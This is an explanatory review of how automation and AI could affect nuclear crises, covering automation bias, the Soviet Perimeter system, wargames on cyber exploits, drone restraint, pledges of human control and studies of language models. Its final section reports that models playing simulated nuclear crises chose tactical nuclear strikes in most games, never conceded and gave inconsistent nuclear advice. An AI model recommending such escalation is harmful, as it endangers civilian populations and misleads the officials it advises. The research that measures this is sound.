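In the automation bias stage, people believe a system works better than it does and stop checking for errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

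The next stage is the trust gap, when the technology has improved but people still remember its failures. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even after better ones became available. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. In the last stage, calibration, experience brings trust into line with how well the technology works.

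Horowitz considers the automation bias stage the most dangerous, provided militaries deploy the technology. He recommends training people in what algorithms can and cannot do. He also notes that a slight trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because it would keep officers alert to errors.

Trust in AI may be especially hard to calibrate with nuclear weapons, because people learn how far to trust a machine by seeing when it is right and wrong. Officers may be able to learn from a warning system's false alarms, but nobody can check how well it detects a large nuclear attack until one happens. Software updates make calibration harder still, because the level of trust officers developed in one version may be wrong for the next.

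A Soviet example shows how bad information can strengthen misplaced trust. The KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to track the balance of power and warn leaders when they would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' suspicions of the United States. The program's assessments then reinforced those suspicions. In 1983 Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack.

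### Who will take the risk

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI, because a country that can retaliate whatever happens gains little from a faster but less reliable system. A country that fears losing its weapons or leaders may think the risk worthwhile. He suggests that Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will find automation more tempting than the United States.

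The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, fits this pattern. Accounts differ, and some former officials say the Soviet Union never put it into service. In the version that Horowitz and colleagues describe, leaders would activate the system during a crisis, and sensors would monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system would check for communications with the military's General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, about 15 minutes to an hour, the system would give launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They would then fire rockets that broadcast launch codes to missile silos.

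The Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about Perimeter, although a secret system seems unable to deter an adversary. Former Soviet officers say it was meant to calm the country's own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. Automation could therefore reduce the incentive to strike first while increasing the risk of an accident. The idea has also attracted some Americans. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin for an AI-based response system in the United States.

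Horowitz's prediction would be weakened if states with secure forces handed warning or launch decisions to AI while states with more vulnerable forces kept people in charge. China could provide a useful test because its nuclear arsenal is growing. If its forces become more secure and it still comes to rely more on automated warning, that would be evidence against the prediction.

Any such test must measure how secure a state feels without relying on what it does with AI. Otherwise researchers could explain away any secure state that automates by saying it was secretly afraid. They would also have to separate the effect of fearing attack from the effect of the type of government. Horowitz argues that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so risky automation there would not show whether the cause was fear of attack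 or distrust of soldiers.

### What players did in a nuclear crisis

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study how people react when nuclear command systems are vulnerable. Over two years, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength had seized a disputed region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

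The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Others learned that the enemy had the same weapon against them. A third group had the exploit and also learned that the enemy had it, and a fourth group was in neither situation.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
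|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | No exploit supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | No exploit supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, almost 90 percent of teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, and teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

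These results go against the common fear that a vulnerable state will rush to use its weapons before it loses them. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent said in the first scenario that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the second. Some doubted their weapons would work at all.

Having an exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces or the systems that control them. All but four of these plans included a cyberattack on nuclear command, and 19 combined it with other kinds of attack. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into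 their plans anyway. These players had good reason to doubt their weapon and mostly did not, which counts against Horowitz's hope that doubt will restrain leaders.

Vulnerability also created a slower danger, because many teams responded by giving launch authority to lower commanders or automating it. One team planned to let commanders retaliate for a successful cyberattack on its nuclear command, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded, and to tell the enemy so. These choices support the prediction that insecure states will be tempted to automate. But Schneider and colleagues don't report how often teams made them in each condition, so it is hard to tell how much the vulnerability contributed.

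The small number of teams also limits the conclusions. If the conditions were about equal in size, the gap between 41 and 28 percent is only about four teams. The pattern in nuclear use is clearer because every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, but there were only about ten such teams. Most players were not experts on nuclear or cyber weapons, and no opponent answered their moves. The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. The game did not test AI, so it is better evidence about overconfidence in a new weapon than about how leaders would treat a particular AI system.

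### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of that year promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a president who makes the final decision could still be acting on an AI system's false warning.

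Xi and Donald Trump discussed the subject again at two meetings in late 2026. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account of the talks, the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse.

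After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

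Bessent's wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". The Patriot crews in Iraq, for example, were involved in every decision to fire. A useful agreement would have to specify what information the human sees, how long they have to decide and whether they can realistically overrule the machine.

Horowitz cites the United States, China, Britain and France as governments that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. None of these promises is a binding treaty. His list does not include Russia, North Korea or Pakistan, which he thinks may be more tempted by automation. He suggests starting with a shared commitment to human control over nuclear launch, which would rule out fully automatic retaliation but still allow AI in early warning. He expects the states least sure they could retaliate after a first strike to be the least willing to sign.

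## How technology affects escalation once war has begun

In a war both sides are already using force, so the question is what makes them intensify it, which strategists call vertical escalation, or spread it to new areas, which they call horizontal escalation.

Either kind can happen on purpose or by mistake. Suppose a missile hits a base that holds nuclear weapons. If the attacker wanted to destroy those weapons, the escalation is intentional. If the attacker was aiming at ordinary missiles on the same base and did not expect the enemy to see a threat to its nuclear forces, the escalation is inadvertent. If the attacker was aiming somewhere else and the guidance failed, the escalation is accidental. The government under attack sees the same explosion in all three cases and may have only minutes to guess whether the escalation was intentional, inadvertent or accidental.

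This kind of inadvertent escalation is a realistic danger. Acton (2018) notes that some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and non-nuclear brigades, and that Russia keeps nuclear-capable bombers alongside other aircraft. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such mixed targets in a conventional war. Talmadge argues that Chinese leaders might view such attacks by the United States especially pessimistically during a war. Limited nuclear use could then seem their least bad choice, even though China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

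### Does technology cause escalation or only enable it?

Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, tests the common fear that new weapons cause escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. The alternative is that politics and strategy create the pressure to escalate, and technology is only an intervening variable that transmits that pressure or speeds it up. On this view, leaders first decide that they want to be able to escalate and then look for weapons that let them.

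Timing helps tell the two apart, because a cause should come before its effect. In 1954 NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy of answering a major Soviet attack with nuclear weapons almost at once. The technology needed to carry out this threat was still rudimentary, according to a review of Talmadge's article in the online magazine South Asian Voices. By the time NATO had weapons good enough for the plan, its policymakers were growing more cautious about escalation.

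Talmadge's other two cases concern precise targeting and the ability to attack an enemy's command and control. These are harder tests for her view because both technologies can make a state fear for its ability to retaliate, and inadvertent escalation starts with that fear. According to Grauer, she finds that, on their own, the technologies she studied rarely created an incentive to escalate. Political and military leaders had chosen to develop these technologies, which could then accelerate pressures that had other origins. Talmadge concludes that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation".

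Talmadge's claim that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation still leaves reason to worry about the technology. If leaders who want to escalate can't do so without a particular weapon, keeping it from them prevents the escalation. Someone could therefore accept everything Talmadge says and still favour strict arms control.

NATO never fought the war that MC 48 planned for, so the case is better evidence about why leaders threaten to escalate than about what they do in war. Planners in 1954 also knew that better nuclear weapons were coming, and an expected technology can shape strategy before it arrives. Three cases from one rivalry can't show how often new weapons drive escalation, only that they don't always drive it.

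The rivalry between India and Pakistan provides a second case. In 2019 India launched airstrikes inside Pakistan after an attack at Pulwama that it blamed on Pakistan. After the air battle that followed, Prime Minister Narendra Modi complained that India had lacked the French Rafale fighter. South Asian Voices points out that India had escalated without the Rafale, because it was determined to punish Pakistan.

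The magazine also counts the 1999 Kargil conflict in Talmadge's favour. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir soon after both countries tested nuclear weapons, but it was using an old plan, and its aims in Kashmir predated its nuclear weapons. This evidence seems weaker to me than the magazine suggests.

Pakistan already had the plan and the motive but acted only after the nuclear tests. This is the order one would expect if having the bomb was a necessary but not sufficient condition for acting, perhaps because it made Pakistani leaders think India would not retaliate too strongly.

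South Asian Voices differs from Talmadge on the advantage of moving first. India and Pakistan are neighbours, distrust each other deeply and are unequal in power, so even a small improvement in one side's capabilities can alarm the other. India's S-400 air defences and its nuclear-armed submarine *Arihant* could make Pakistan fear a first strike that it could not retaliate against. Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons could tempt India to strike the Pakistani leadership before Pakistan used them. These scenarios have no precedent, and the magazine still attributes escalation mainly to policy and strategy. But they suggest that the same weapon can matter more in one rivalry than in another.

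### Why losing a drone may lead to less retaliation

Some technologies may limit escalation. When a Russian drone crossed into Turkey's airspace in October 2015, Turkish forces shot it down, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, attributes the difference to what he calls remote-controlled restraint. Losing a drone does less harm than losing a crew, so leaders see less need to weaken the enemy or protect their reputation. It also causes less anger, and angry people take more risks to get revenge. A government can also keep the loss quiet more easily when there is no captured pilot. After Iran shot down an American navy drone worth $130 million, Donald Trump pointed out that "we had nobody in the drone."

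One pair of incidents can't settle the question, because the second shootdown might have provoked more anger simply because it came second. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran wargames in which national security professionals planned a response after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He repeated the games with different participants and checked the findings with a survey experiment on military officers. The results supported his theory that leaders respond with more restraint when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft.

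A later survey of foreign policy experts from several countries fits this pattern. In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) used the experts' answers to rank military actions and found that the more physically present and visible an action was, the higher it ranked on the escalation ladder.

But governments may also send drones on missions that they would consider too dangerous for a crew. If a state flies three times as many missions with drones as it would with crewed aircraft, and the enemy shoots down the same share of them, the overall risk falls only if each drone loss is less than a third as likely to cause escalation. The wargames measured responses to a loss, not how many more losses there would be. They also concern only the side that loses the drone, and people whose soldiers or cities a drone has bombed have no similar reason for restraint.

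### Threats that no person has to carry out

In Talmadge's Cold War cases, technology was rarely enough to cause escalation by itself, partly because a person still had to decide to escalate. With an automated launch system, leaders would make the political decision when they switched the system on, and a sensor signal could then be enough to start a nuclear attack.

A government might want such a system because nuclear threats are hard to believe. If the opponent can retaliate, carrying out the threat would be close to suicidal. Thomas Schelling compared the problem to two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, which makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in.

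Governments can raise the risk of nuclear war by putting missiles on high alert or by letting junior commanders launch them, but a person must still choose to fire and might refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that automation leaves less doubt that the missiles will be launched, because the consequences of nuclear war don't affect a computer's decision unless someone programs them in.

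The experiment tested the idea with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

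The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one sample of members of Parliament. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left Putin in control.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
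| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Respondents who read about the automated threat were told that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this statement out of the later studies because a real system might let someone override the computer.

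The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent under both threats, yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from a machine. On either explanation, automation would work for a different reason than the theory gives.

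Making the threat explicit also raised the politicians' opposition to crossing the line more than automating it did. On a seven-point scale, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised opposition by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18.

Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real opponent would find it hard to verify whether it was. The experiment therefore shows what an automated threat might achieve once people believe it.

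If such a threat works, NATO holds back and the war stays smaller. But if the sensors mistake a civilian aircraft for a bomber, the system could start a nuclear war that neither side wants, and the features that make the threat believable also make the error hard to stop. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly left the final step to duty officers.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

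Governments are more likely to take advice from AI than to give it launch authority. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia and Pakistan, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. But defence ministries are starting to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and these could influence which options reach a leader.

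Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

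At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

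The bottom row is misleading unless readers know that, under the accident rule, an action could escalate beyond what the model chose. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action to that level, while Gemini chose all-out war once.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne suspects that safety training gave the model a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, though he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

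No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

The scoring may explain much of this. Each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A player trying to win under those rules has little reason to concede. Payne takes the results as a sign that the taboo against nuclear use did not restrain the models, but the models may also have been responding to scoring that rewarded escalation. The rules can't explain the differences between the models, since all three played under the same ones.

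### How much the answers depend on the question

For the study by Jensen and colleagues, two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. They ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

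Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers here, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games can't come from the choice of model alone. Part of the gap comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games. GPT-5.2 used them in 64 percent of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring and from pressure that builds over a long game.

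The same model can also give different advice when asked the same question again. In the benchmark, all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could get a nuclear threat as the top recommendation when a colleague with the same question would not. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

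The country a model was advising affected its choices more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries a bias, because some may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

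All their prompts were in English, which a North Korean or Pakistani ministry might not use. Changing only the language can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a fictional conflict in which launching a nuclear weapon was always the winning move. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

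A government can therefore use these tests to check whether a model's advice is unstable, and whether a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another. The tests can't show whether the advice is worse than what officials would give, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people make the same decisions. An earlier wargame without nuclear options, about a conflict between the United States and China, compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

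The tests also don't show what leaders would do with the advice. A president might ignore a model that recommended a nuclear threat, or might trust it too much, as the Patriot crews trusted their radar. Researchers could use Lin-Greenberg's method to study this by giving groups of officials the same war scenario, randomly assigning some groups an AI adviser, and comparing how far each group escalates.
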